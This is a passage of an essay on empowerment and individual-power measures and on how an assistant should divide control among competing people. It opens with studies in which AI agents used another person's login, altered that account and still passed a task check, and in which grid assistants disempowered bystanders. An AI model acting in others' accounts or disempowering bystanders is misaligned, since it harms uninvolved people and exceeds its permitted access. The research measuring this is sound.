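To find out what would lead an agent to act in another person's account, So and colleagues replaced the user's login for one app with another person's valid login, described as the user's. All seven models they tested acted in the other person's account, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed something there in 4 to 15 runs. The agents had some excuse in this stress test, because the notes presented the login as the user's and the simulation gave them no way to ask. When the user's own login was also in memory, the number of runs in which the agent acted in the other person's account fell from 31 to 1 for DeepSeek Flash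 and to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the login's owner, agents acted in the wrong account 92 times without the name and once with it. Unlike the grid assistants, which had no reason to treat a bystander's space differently from empty space, most of these agents left other people's accounts alone once they could tell whose they were. When the notes mistakenly named the user as the owner, much of the misuse came back.

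Tests of whether an agent completes its task can miss the harm. In 29 runs studied by So and colleagues, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. Detailed records were available for 28 of these runs, and in 19 the agent had changed the other person's account. In one run, DeepSeek Flash ignored a tag naming the owner, used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and passed all nine of the check's tests. Here the user did gain at the other person's expense, as in a local tradeoff, and the check covered only what the user had asked for.

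## Does losing measured control mean losing anything a person wants?

Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered whenever their measured control falls, whether or not they had any use for what they lost. Closing a road lowers a driver's empowerment even if she never takes it. We need a measure that includes goals to tell whether people competing for empowerment are competing for anything they care about. Stavrianos's POWER includes goals, but it assumes that people always find their best action. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, allows for human error.

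### Counting the goals a person can attain

For each goal a person might have, Heitzig and Potham ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. Goals that take longer count for less. If goal $g$ takes $\tau_g$ steps to attain from state $s$, the person's capability for it is

$$C(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau_g}\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and the term is zero if the person never attains the goal. Individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

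$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $I$ does not denote mutual information. Because of the logarithm, a person's power over two unrelated matters adds up. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham recommend 2), so attaining a few goals reliably counts for more than attaining many unreliably.

Suppose a machine with two buttons sells four kinds of fruit, and each kind is a possible goal for Ben. The table does not account for delay.

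| What the buttons do | Ben's capabilities | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives a different fruit for certain | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each tosses a coin between two fruits, with no fruit on both buttons | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Both toss a coin between the same two fruits | ½, ½, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |

With two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and Ben has 1 bit of individual power. With two separate coin tosses, each of the four capabilities counts as a quarter, so the sum is 1 and his individual power is zero. His empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because each fruit can come from only one button. With an exponent of 1, his individual power would also be the same in both cases.

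In the last row, Ben's choice makes no difference and his power is negative. Heitzig and Potham interpret this as chance having the power that Ben lacks. With an exponent of 2, pure chance among $k$ goals gives a value of $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the value for full control. In their general model, at least one goal already holds in the current state, so individual power cannot fall below zero.

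Human error can make the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose Ben chooses from a menu and is nine times as likely to pick the item he wants as any one of the others.

| Items on the menu | Chance that Ben gets what he wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 3 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0 | 6 |

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives eight as the best number of items for Ben. If somebody cut his menu from 64 items to 8, he would lose 3 bits of empowerment and gain 1.34 bits of individual power. But he could no longer get any of the other 56 items, each of which he had a one in eight chance of getting before. Whether the shorter menu is better for him depends on how much reliability is worth, and the choice of exponent in the formula is an assumption about that.

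### From goals to bits

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If $G$ is the goal, $A$ the person's actions and $\xi$ the resulting trajectory of states, then

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi \mid s) \le I(A \to \xi \mid s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The leftmost term, $B(s)$, is a minimum that rises with individual power. The terms after it are, in order, goal revelation, the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, and empowerment.

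The right inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over policies. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The proof of the left one uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. The observer's success rate is at least the average capability. Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how uncertain a successful guesser can be, converts that rate into a minimum number of bits. The proof assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no trajectory attains two of them.

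For example, suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise keeps the money. Ben is equally likely to want either drink. An observer can tell which one he wanted when the machine works, but learns nothing when it fails. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits, and so is Ben's empowerment. With an exponent of 1, his individual power is 0.85 bits, which guarantees at least 0.53 bits of goal revelation.

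### Control over the wrong things

High individual power guarantees some empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment and no individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms and can also flip seven switches unrelated to any goal. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond.

If the switches respond, the person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or wait). Over three steps, that gives 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't enter any room. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. That gives only 13 trajectories, or 3.7 bits, but the person can attain every goal. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore chooses the switches. Adding switches or steps can make the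 difference in empowerment as large as we like.

A person can also lose every goal without losing any bits. Suppose somebody swaps the drinks machine's wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what Ben wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, as does his empowerment. But if he keeps pressing the button for the drink he wants, he never gets it, and both capabilities fall to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no such swap can change goal revelation, since the measure doesn't depend on which outcome belongs to which goal.

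The proof assumes that the person's behaviour stays fixed. Ben would probably notice the swap after a drink or two and start pressing the other button, which would restore his capabilities. If the machine swapped its wires at random before each purchase, he could not adapt, but his empowerment would also fall to zero. The swap is therefore a lasting problem mainly for people who can't learn how the interface works. Learning does not help the person with the seven switches, because none of their actions opens a door.

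Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states that a person could be in. Each state offered eight actions with random chances of leading to five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. On average, the states had 0.59 bits of empowerment, 0.50 bits of goal revelation and a guaranteed minimum of 0.27 bits.

Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments. Goal revelation and the guaranteed minimum, which ranks these states in the same order as individual power, agreed on the best state in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement. Disagreements were also usually small. The state with the most individual power ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal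 revelation.

The paper acknowledges that these environments favour agreement because they contain no irrelevant switches or swapped wires. Agreement also fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. So empowerment is a fair guide to attainable goals when every outcome matters to somebody, but it can be a very poor one when most outcomes are irrelevant to everyone.

### The car again

These experiments involve one person at a time, but the same gap can occur when two people share a resource. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben can each reach 2 places on foot and 8 by car, including those 2. Suppose Ben only ever wants to go to the shop or the park, which are both within walking distance. Ana might want to go to any of 4 places, 2 of which she can reach only by car.

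| Who has the car | Ana's empowerment | Ben's empowerment | Ana's individual power | Ben's individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ana | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

If Ben hands over the car, he loses 2 bits of empowerment and Ana gains 2, so control is zero-sum. But he can still go everywhere he wants, and she can now reach two more of her destinations. Measured by individual power, she gains 1 bit and he loses nothing.

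The table leaves out the time it takes to walk. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 for every ten minutes, and each trip takes Ben thirty minutes on foot instead of ten by car. Ben can still reach every destination, but his capability for each falls from 0.9 to 0.73, and his individual power falls by 0.6 bits.

Now suppose that Ben can reach his workplace and a clinic only by car. An assistant gives the car to Ana and, to make up for it, gives Ben a lamp with four colours. He can go to 2 places on foot and choose any of 4 colours, which makes 8 possible outcomes, so he has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as he had with the car.

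Ana's empowerment has risen from 1 bit to 3, so measured in bits, this arrangement is exactly as good as buying a second car. But Ben can no longer reach either place he wanted to go. Both of his capabilities are zero, so his individual power has no finite value, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### What counts as an outcome

Ben's empowerment stays at 3 bits in that example only because we count the lamp's colour as part of the outcome. If we count only where he ends up, it falls from 3 bits to 1, and the handover is zero-sum again.

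On the staircase, the same choice of outcome can make rivalry disappear. Ana and Ben share 1 bit if the outcome is whether the lamp is on. If the outcome is the position of both switches, each has 1 bit whatever the other does. The wiring is the same in both cases, and whether the stairs are lit depends only on whether the lamp is on.

Salge and colleagues describe a similar effect for one agent in a grid with a box it can push. If the agent's sensors register only its own position, it has the same empowerment everywhere. If they also register the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, even though it can't do anything new. So if Ana took the box away, Ben's measured loss would depend on whether his sensors registered it.

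Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, suggest using such choices deliberately. For example, counting only location sensors makes an agent seek places from which it can best control its future location. They also point out that empowerment depends on what the agent knows at the start. An agent that can step in four directions on an endless grid has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict where any step will lead, and from its own point of view it has no empowerment.

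How far ahead we look matters just as much. Suppose Ben lives in a ring of 16 rooms and can move to a neighbouring room or stay put at each step. Ana shuts a door to keep her side of the building warm, so Ben can now go only two rooms to his right, though he can still go all the way round to the left.

| Steps ahead | Rooms Ben can reach, door open | Rooms Ben can reach, door shut | Ben's loss (bits) |
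|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 8 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

With a short lookahead, the door is too far away to affect Ben's empowerment, and with a long one, he has time for the detour. Ana's gain appears to reduce his empowerment only when the lookahead is between the two. Salge and colleagues give extreme examples of short and long lookaheads in their 2013 introduction. Looking one step ahead, an agent locked in a room has as much empowerment as one in an open field, if no wall is right next to it. Looking 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 squares, an agent can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere.

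*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes the time horizon as the essential free parameter of empowerment, although it finds that a system's dynamics can sometimes suggest a natural value. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that one must also fix the resolution before calculating empowerment. For example, if Ana puts a table in Ben's room, he loses control over his position when it is measured to the nearest metre, but not when it is measured only by which room he is in.

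The result also depends on what we assume about other people. If we treat Ana's random flips of her staircase switch as noise, as Shah and colleagues would, Ben has no control over the lamp. If he can see her switch before he acts, he has 1 bit of control, because he can always set the lamp the way he wants.

Such assumptions can also change what an assistant learns to do. Yang and colleagues calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. They think this is why their empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander than their goal-inference assistant did, because the empowerment assistant already allowed for the bystander's movements. But the assumption could also give an assistant more reason to freeze the bystander, since random movement near the user adds noise that freezing would remove.

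Individual power depends on similar assumptions. Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's capabilities by averaging over all the goals other people might have. If Ana might or might not want the car, Ben's capability for getting to work by car could be one half. But if she actually takes it every morning, he never gets there that way.

### The case for plain empowerment

Empowerment can be measured without a list of goals or a model of how people pursue them. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment is meant to capture this kind of preparedness, using only how an agent's actions can affect what it senses.

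On this view, Ben did lose something when he gave up the car, even though he only wanted to go to the shop and the park. Next year he may need the clinic. Individual power would count that loss only if the clinic were on his list of possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham don't try to work out what a person wants, because they argue that human goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour. But their measure still needs a set of possible goals, and they warn that this set can be mistaken or manipulated, for example by splitting some goals into many more variants than others. Suppose an assistant's list of Ben's goals includes his workplace, the clinic and each of the lamp's four colours. With the car, he can reach the workplace or the clinic, which gives him 1 bit of individual power. With only the lamp, he can choose any of the four colours, which gives him 2 bits, so losing the car appears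 to have made him more powerful.

To avoid such distortions, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. Ben's individual power in this example would then equal his empowerment, 3 bits whether he has the car or the lamp, so it wouldn't show his loss either. Leaving out the list of goals makes a measure harder to manipulate, but it also gives the lamp the same value as the car.

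A middle course is to use goals to check a system without training it on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for goal revelation, which an operator can estimate from records of past use. It depends on how often people attain the goal they pursue, $p$, and how often they would attain a goal by chance, $q$:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \ge p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

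If a service handles four equally common kinds of request, and each session satisfies one of them, $q$ is one quarter. If people get what they asked for 90% of the time, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. It falls to zero if they succeed only as often as chance, but rises to 0.42 bits if they never succeed, so an operator also has to watch the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the minimum as a training reward, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement.

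The calculation also requires knowing each person's goal. An assistant's records may include what its user asked for, but will rarely include what a bystander was trying to do.

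## What does an assistant do when the people it serves compete for the same control?

An assistant that works only for Ana gives Ben's control no weight. An obvious correction is to have it work for both of them and add up their empowerment:

$$J = \mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ana}} + \mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ben}}$$

Yang and colleagues tested this joint empowerment objective as a remedy for bystander disempowerment. It rules out any action that reduces Ben's empowerment by more bits than it increases Ana's. But when Ana and Ben compete for the same control, the sum of their empowerment often gives the assistant no reason to share that control between them.

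### When every division has the same total

In the household with one car, the person with the car has 3 bits of empowerment and the other has 1. The total is 4 bits whether Ana has the car every day, Ben does, or they alternate. The assistant's objective does not favour any of these arrangements, so something else determines who gets the car.

A small estimation error can lead the assistant to give the car to the same person every day. Suppose its map leaves out one of the 8 places Ben can drive to. The assistant then credits him with $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits when he has the car, which makes that arrangement worth 3.81 bits instead of 4. Ana gets the car, and she keeps getting it because the map has the same error each day. If the errors were random and new each morning, chance would decide who got the car. A rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first option on a list, also favours the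 same person every time.

Engineers meet the same tie when they divide a radio channel among several transmitters. Shum and Sung (2006), in *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel*, give an example with four transmitters whose power budgets are 2, 8, 200 and 300, with a noise level of 1. Together they can send 4.50 bits. One division gives the strongest transmitter 4.12 bits and leaves 0.38 for the other three. Another gives the four 0.79, 0.94, 1.38 and 1.38 bits. Shum and Sung prove that, in channels of this kind, the division that does most for the weakest transmitters always reaches the largest possible total. A rule that considers only the total would still rank these two divisions equally.

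The total is constant only if the assistant counts control that people can have at the same time. On the staircase, Ana and Ben can have only 1 bit of control between them, yet $J$ is 2 while neither touches the switches and falls to 1 if Ben starts flipping his at random. An assistant that maximizes $J$ therefore has an incentive to discourage both of them from using the switches. Using effective empowerment removes this incentive, because people who never flip a switch have no effective empowerment.

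### Small advantages and fixed weights

Suppose a day with the car is worth 2 extra bits to Ana and 2.1 to Ben. If Ana has the car on a fraction $t$ of days, the average total is

$$J = (1 + 2t) + \big(1 + 2.1(1-t)\big) = 4.1 - 0.1t$$

This is largest when $t = 0$, so Ben gets the car every day. Ana has 2 bits a day less than if she had the car, and the total is only 0.1 higher.

Weighting Ana's and Ben's control differently does not make the assistant prefer sharing. If Ana's control has weight $w$ and Ben's has weight $1-w$, an extra day for Ana changes the score by $2w - 2.1(1-w)$. This is negative when $w$ is below about 0.512, so Ben gets every day, and positive when $w$ is above that, so Ana gets every day. At the threshold, all divisions tie again. This happens because the possible divisions lie on a straight line, and a weighted sum is always largest at one end of a line unless it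 is the same all along it.

The assistant may divide a resource between people if each additional part is worth less to them than the one before. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if the weight it gives Alice's interests is below one third, and gives Alice the whole cake if that weight is above two thirds. Between those thresholds, it gives each of them half.

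Control can have diminishing returns too. Suppose an assistant has 4 units of power to divide between heat pumps in two well-insulated rooms. Draughts create a noise level of 1 in Ana's room and 3 in Ben's. Water-filling, the method Ana used earlier to divide her own budget between temperature and lighting, maximises their total control. It gives Ana 3 units and Ben 1, which gives her 1 bit of control and him 0.21. To give them 0.5 bits each, the assistant would have to give Ana 1 unit and Ben 3. If it had only 2 units, it would maximise the total by giving Ana both.

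Maximising a total can leave one person with nothing even when the frontier is curved. Shum and Sung also consider one mast that divides its power among several phones, and show that the total data rate is largest when all the power goes to the phone with the least noise. With a power of 10 and two phones with noise levels of 1 and 1.1, the clearer phone receives 1.73 bits and the other none. Sending each phone 0.86 bits instead would lower the total by only about 0.015 bits. These bits measure data received, not control, but the trade-off has the same form. At every point on this frontier, shifting power to the clearer phone gains it more than the other loses. For the total to be largest when both receive something, the gain and the loss must be equal somewhere between the two ends of the frontier.

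Fixed weights have another drawback when people disagree about the facts. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values the whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Before they see it, both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ from that robot, compared with 20 from half a cake.

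A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this plan. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot then observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and she gets the whole cake. The plan is a bet that appeals to both people only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. If red and green are equally likely, each person gets 15 on average, which is less than half a cake is worth to them.

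### Four rules for one car

Now suppose Ben can drive to 16 places, while Ana can still drive to only 8. Each can reach 2 on foot. With the car, Ben has 4 bits and Ana has 3. Without it, each has 1. If they alternate days, Ana averages 2 bits and Ben 2.5. The table scores each arrangement by the sum of their bits, the product, and the smaller of the two.

| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
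|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always has the car | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben always has the car | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| They alternate | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |

The sum gives Ben the car every day, while the other two rules favour alternating. Destounis, Paschos and Gesbert (2018), in *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels*, use a single family of rules that contains all three. Each rule maximizes the sum of $g_\alpha(x_k)$, where $x_k$ is what person $k$ gets and

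$$g_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \;\text{ for } \alpha \neq 1, \qquad g_1(x) = \log x$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the plain sum. With $\alpha = 1$, it is a sum of logarithms, which ranks arrangements in the same order as the product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts. For the arrangements in the table, the choice switches from Ben to alternating as $\alpha$ rises past about 0.51.

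Ana and Ben could also divide the days unequally. If Ana has the car on a fraction $t$ of days, she averages $1 + 2t$ bits and Ben averages $4 - 3t$. The next table shows the division under each rule, including the mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Without one here, both would walk.

| Rule | Ana's share of days | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Total |
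|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Product | 5 in 12 | 1.83 | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Product of gains over walking | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst-off person | 3 in 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The last rule gives Ana the car more often because she gets less out of it. The product of gains, $2t \times 3(1-t)$, is largest when each person has the car half the time, however many places Ben can drive to. The plain product depends on what else people control. If we also count a lamp in each person's room, both have 1 more bit whoever has the car, and the plain product cuts Ana's share from five days in twelve to one in three, although nothing about the car has changed.

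Destounis and colleagues call the fraction of the total that a fair rule gives up the "price of fairness". It is 10% when Ana and Ben alternate. This fraction can be much larger when somebody gets very little out of the resource. In a simulation of a mobile network with ten well-placed phones, adding one with a signal 20 decibels weaker reduced the total by almost 10% under the product rule. Adding ten such phones reduced it by 40%. Destounis and colleagues propose blocking some users for a while and being fair to the rest. That may be acceptable for a phone that is temporarily in a basement, but a home assistant that did the same would stop serving Ana whenever she was hard to help.

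### Adding bits or adding places

Because bits are logarithms, adding two people's bits multiplies their numbers of options. If Ana can reach $N_A$ places and Ben $N_B$, then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ana}} + \mathfrak{E}_{\text{Ben}} = \log_2(N_A N_B)$$

An assistant that instead added up the number of places each person can reach would sometimes choose differently. Suppose the household could trade Ben's car for two small ones, each of which would let its driver reach 8 places.

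| Arrangement | Ana's places | Ben's places | Total places | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps the large car | 2 | 16 | 18 | 5 |
| Two small cars | 8 | 8 | 16 | 6 |

The large car is the better choice if we total the places people can reach, but the two small cars are better if we total the bits. Taking Ana from 2 places to 4 adds one bit, as does taking Ben from 16 to 32, so a sum of bits already favours the person with fewer options.

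That leaning did not help Ana when one car had to serve both her and Ben. Each day with the car multiplies the number of ways she could spend her week by 4, since she has 8 destinations that day instead of 2. Each day multiplies Ben's number by 8, however many days he already has, so the logarithm never reduces the value of another day for him.

### A test of the joint objective

The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of Yang and colleagues' 110 layouts with a key. They then tried the joint objective in all 110, training a new assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment, weighted equally. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Over all 106, the user collected less reward than with the first assistant, and the bystander collected more.

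We can work out what to expect if both assistants do exactly what their objectives ask. Let $u_1$ and $b_1$ be the user's and bystander's empowerment with the assistant that serves only the user, and $u_2$ and $b_2$ the same quantities with the joint assistant. The first assistant maximizes the user's empowerment, so $u_1 \ge u_2$. The second maximizes the sum, so $u_2 + b_2 \ge u_1 + b_1$. Together these give

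$$b_2 - b_1 \;\ge\; u_1 - u_2 \;\ge\; 0$$

Under the joint assistant, the bystander gains at least as much control as the user loses. If control were exactly zero-sum, these amounts would be equal, and the joint assistant would have no reason to return any control to the bystander. The bystander's gain in about half the layouts therefore suggests that control there was only partly rivalrous. The first assistant had probably taken more from the bystander than it gave the user, for instance by pushing a box into a hallway to clear a little more space.

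The user's reward fell, which suggests that the two people competed for something, though it may have been the assistant's time rather than control over the grid. A user who waits while the assistant frees someone else collects less reward, even if both end up with room to move. In one layout that Yang and colleagues plot, the user's empowerment fell too, but both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

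The layouts without a significant change are harder to interpret. Some may have been zero-sum. In others, the user may have gained more from the block than the bystander lost, so blocking would have raised the sum of their empowerment. The program's estimate of empowerment could also be responsible. It treats every move after the first as random, so somebody shut in a pocket of two tiles may score only slightly higher than somebody frozen in place, which would give an assistant little reward for a partial rescue.

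Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to a 2020 study by van der Heiden and colleagues, but that study rewarded the group's combined control. Combined control can be smaller than the sum of the members' separate empowerments, as on the staircase. All agents in the study's tasks also shared a goal, so the good results do not show how a sum of separate empowerments works for people who compete.

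Yang and colleagues chose equal weights for their test and acknowledge that there is no agreed way to decide whom to favour. They also point out that the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take. The assistant has this information in the grid, but in a busy corridor it would have to guess what each passer-by can do.

### Reasons to exaggerate

If an assistant asks people what they can do, they may have a reason to mislead it. When Ben can drive to 16 places and Ana to 8, an assistant that maximizes the sum of their bits gives Ben the car every day. If Ana says she could drive to 32, the assistant credits her with 5 bits, the total for giving her the car becomes 6, and she gets it every day. The assistant could not easily detect the lie by watching her, because empowerment includes places she could go but never does.

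Research on assistance games studies this problem in terms of people's goals. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose goals it does not know at first. Both want the same outcome, so the person has good reason to make those goals clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people, called principals. The robot tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares about their own, so a person can gain by misleading the robot.

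Suppose a robot learns what temperature to keep a shared room at by watching Ana and Ben each choose a setting and averaging the two. Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 22. If both choose the temperature they want, the room will be at 20. But if Ben sets the dial to 26, the average is 22, which is what he wants. Ana can respond by choosing 10, which brings the average back to 18, and the two can go on until they reach the ends of the dial.

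Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, show that this works against a widely used way of learning from demonstrations. The robot adopts behaviour whose measurable features match the average of what people showed it. If there are $N$ people and person $i$ wants the average to be $\phi_i^*$, their best demonstration has features as close as possible to

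$$N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_j$$

where $\phi_j$ describes what person $j$ demonstrated. For Ben, this gives $2 \times 22 - 18 = 26$. A computer can find such a demonstration quickly even when it is a whole path through a grid, so the difficulty of the calculation gives little protection. In the first paper's grid experiment, one person did best to be honest when the other wanted something similar, and to mislead the robot when the other wanted something different.

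Choosing another method does not remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people can have any goals and the procedure does not use chance, it must either let one person choose or limit the possible outcomes to two. If it does use chance, it must be a lottery over procedures of roughly these kinds. Economists often avoid this result by charging people for the inconvenience they cause others, but Fickinger and colleagues do not assume that a robot can charge its users.

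Their solution is for the robot to learn from actions whose consequences affect the people who take them. If Ben has to sit in the room at 26 degrees while the robot watches, exaggerating makes him less comfortable. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the demonstration's own consequences relative to the consequences of what the robot does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a person who demonstrates dishonestly loses at least $\beta$ during the demonstration and gains at most $M$ afterwards, so honesty is always best when $\beta$ is greater than $M$.

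People also have less reason to vote dishonestly when the group's decision makes up a smaller part of their payoff. Suppose Ana and two others vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and chance breaks ties. Each person's payoffs for the three options add up to 1. If one of the others votes for Ana's second choice and the other votes for her third, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth one third to her on average. She does better by voting for her second choice if it is worth more than one third, which is true for one third of all possible sets of payoffs. If each voter also receives the payoff of the option they vote for, whether or not it wins, voting for her second choice is better in only one ninth of them.

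The robot may learn too little from people's choices even when they choose honestly. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the largest total, 0.8, but it is nobody's favourite, so a robot that sees only favourites will miss it. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people take turns to choose and rewarding them only for options they have not chosen before, which leads each person to reveal a full ranking.

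Later research found similar limits in the training of current AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and training steers the system towards the ones they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under existing methods for combining them, including one that maximizes the payoff of the worst-off person. It also proves that under another method, which maximizes average payoff, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

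Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ people, any method that makes honesty the best strategy for everyone can still end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best total payoff. Gibbard's theorem implies that the method may have to follow one person's preferences, and everyone else may want the opposite.

A proposed method based on medians does better under extra assumptions. If three people want the room at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the median is 20. If the person who wants 22 asks for 30 instead, the median is still 20, so exaggerating gains nothing. The method applies this idea separately to each feature of the outcome and allows for uncertainty in its estimates. Being honest is then nearly the best strategy, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

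The proof requires that the system can set each feature independently of the others. This is not possible when three people share one car, because if one has it on three days in four, the other two can share only the remaining day. The guarantee can therefore fail where control is rivalrous.

### Assistants that take instructions from several people

Language-model assistants in workplaces already receive conflicting requests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe such an assistant as maximizing a weighted sum of its users' interests, with weights that somebody else sets. They tested 26 models. In one task, each user has a rank, and the assistant must follow the higher-ranking user when instructions conflict. For some of these models, the table gives the percentage of cases where the model carried out the right instructions correctly.

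| Model | Compatible requests | Conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 |

In another task, the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited all required attendees. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases overall, with 85.2% when people gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when they gave only part of it. An assistant that adds up people's control faces a similar difficulty, because it has to find out what each of them could do.

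These tests measure whether a model follows a rule about whose request comes first, not which rule it should follow. A strict ranking is an extreme set of weights. If Ana outranked Ben, she would have the car every day, even if he could drive it to a thousand places. Yang, Zhu and colleagues say that their ranking is part of the test, not a recommendation, and that people should be able to contest an assistant's decision. They also warn that a model with no rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively. If every way of dividing the car has the same total, assertive wording could decide how Ana and Ben share it.

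## Can an objective protect the person who would lose?

An assistant that maximizes the sum of Ana's and Ben's bits will take Ana's last bit of control if Ben gains slightly more than one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a total in which a loss counts for more the less power a person has. In August 2026 they published a revision that derives the formula from axioms. If $I_h$ is person $h$'s individual power in bits, the group's aggregate power is

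$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number $\xi$ is positive and sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. The 2025 paper uses $\xi = 1$. If Ana can then attain any of $N_A$ goals for certain and Ben any of $N_B$, the formula becomes

$$P = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{N_A} + \frac{1}{N_B}\right)$$

Someone with few options contributes a large fraction to the sum, which lowers $P$. Extra options for someone who already has many make little difference to $P$.

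In the household where Ana can drive to 8 places and Ben to 16, and each can walk to 2, suppose every place is a possible goal. Individual power then equals empowerment, and $\xi = 1$ gives these scores:

| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Sum of bits | $2^{-I}$ for Ana and Ben | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always has the car | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 + 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Ben always has the car | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 + 0.0625 | 0.83 |
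| They alternate | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 + 0.177 | 1.23 |

Alternating now ranks first, although the sum is larger when Ben has the car every day. If Ana and Ben can divide the days in any proportion, $P$ is highest when Ana has the car 48% of the time. When $\xi$ is very large, only the worst-off person matters, and when it is close to zero, the ranking is almost the same as under the plain sum.

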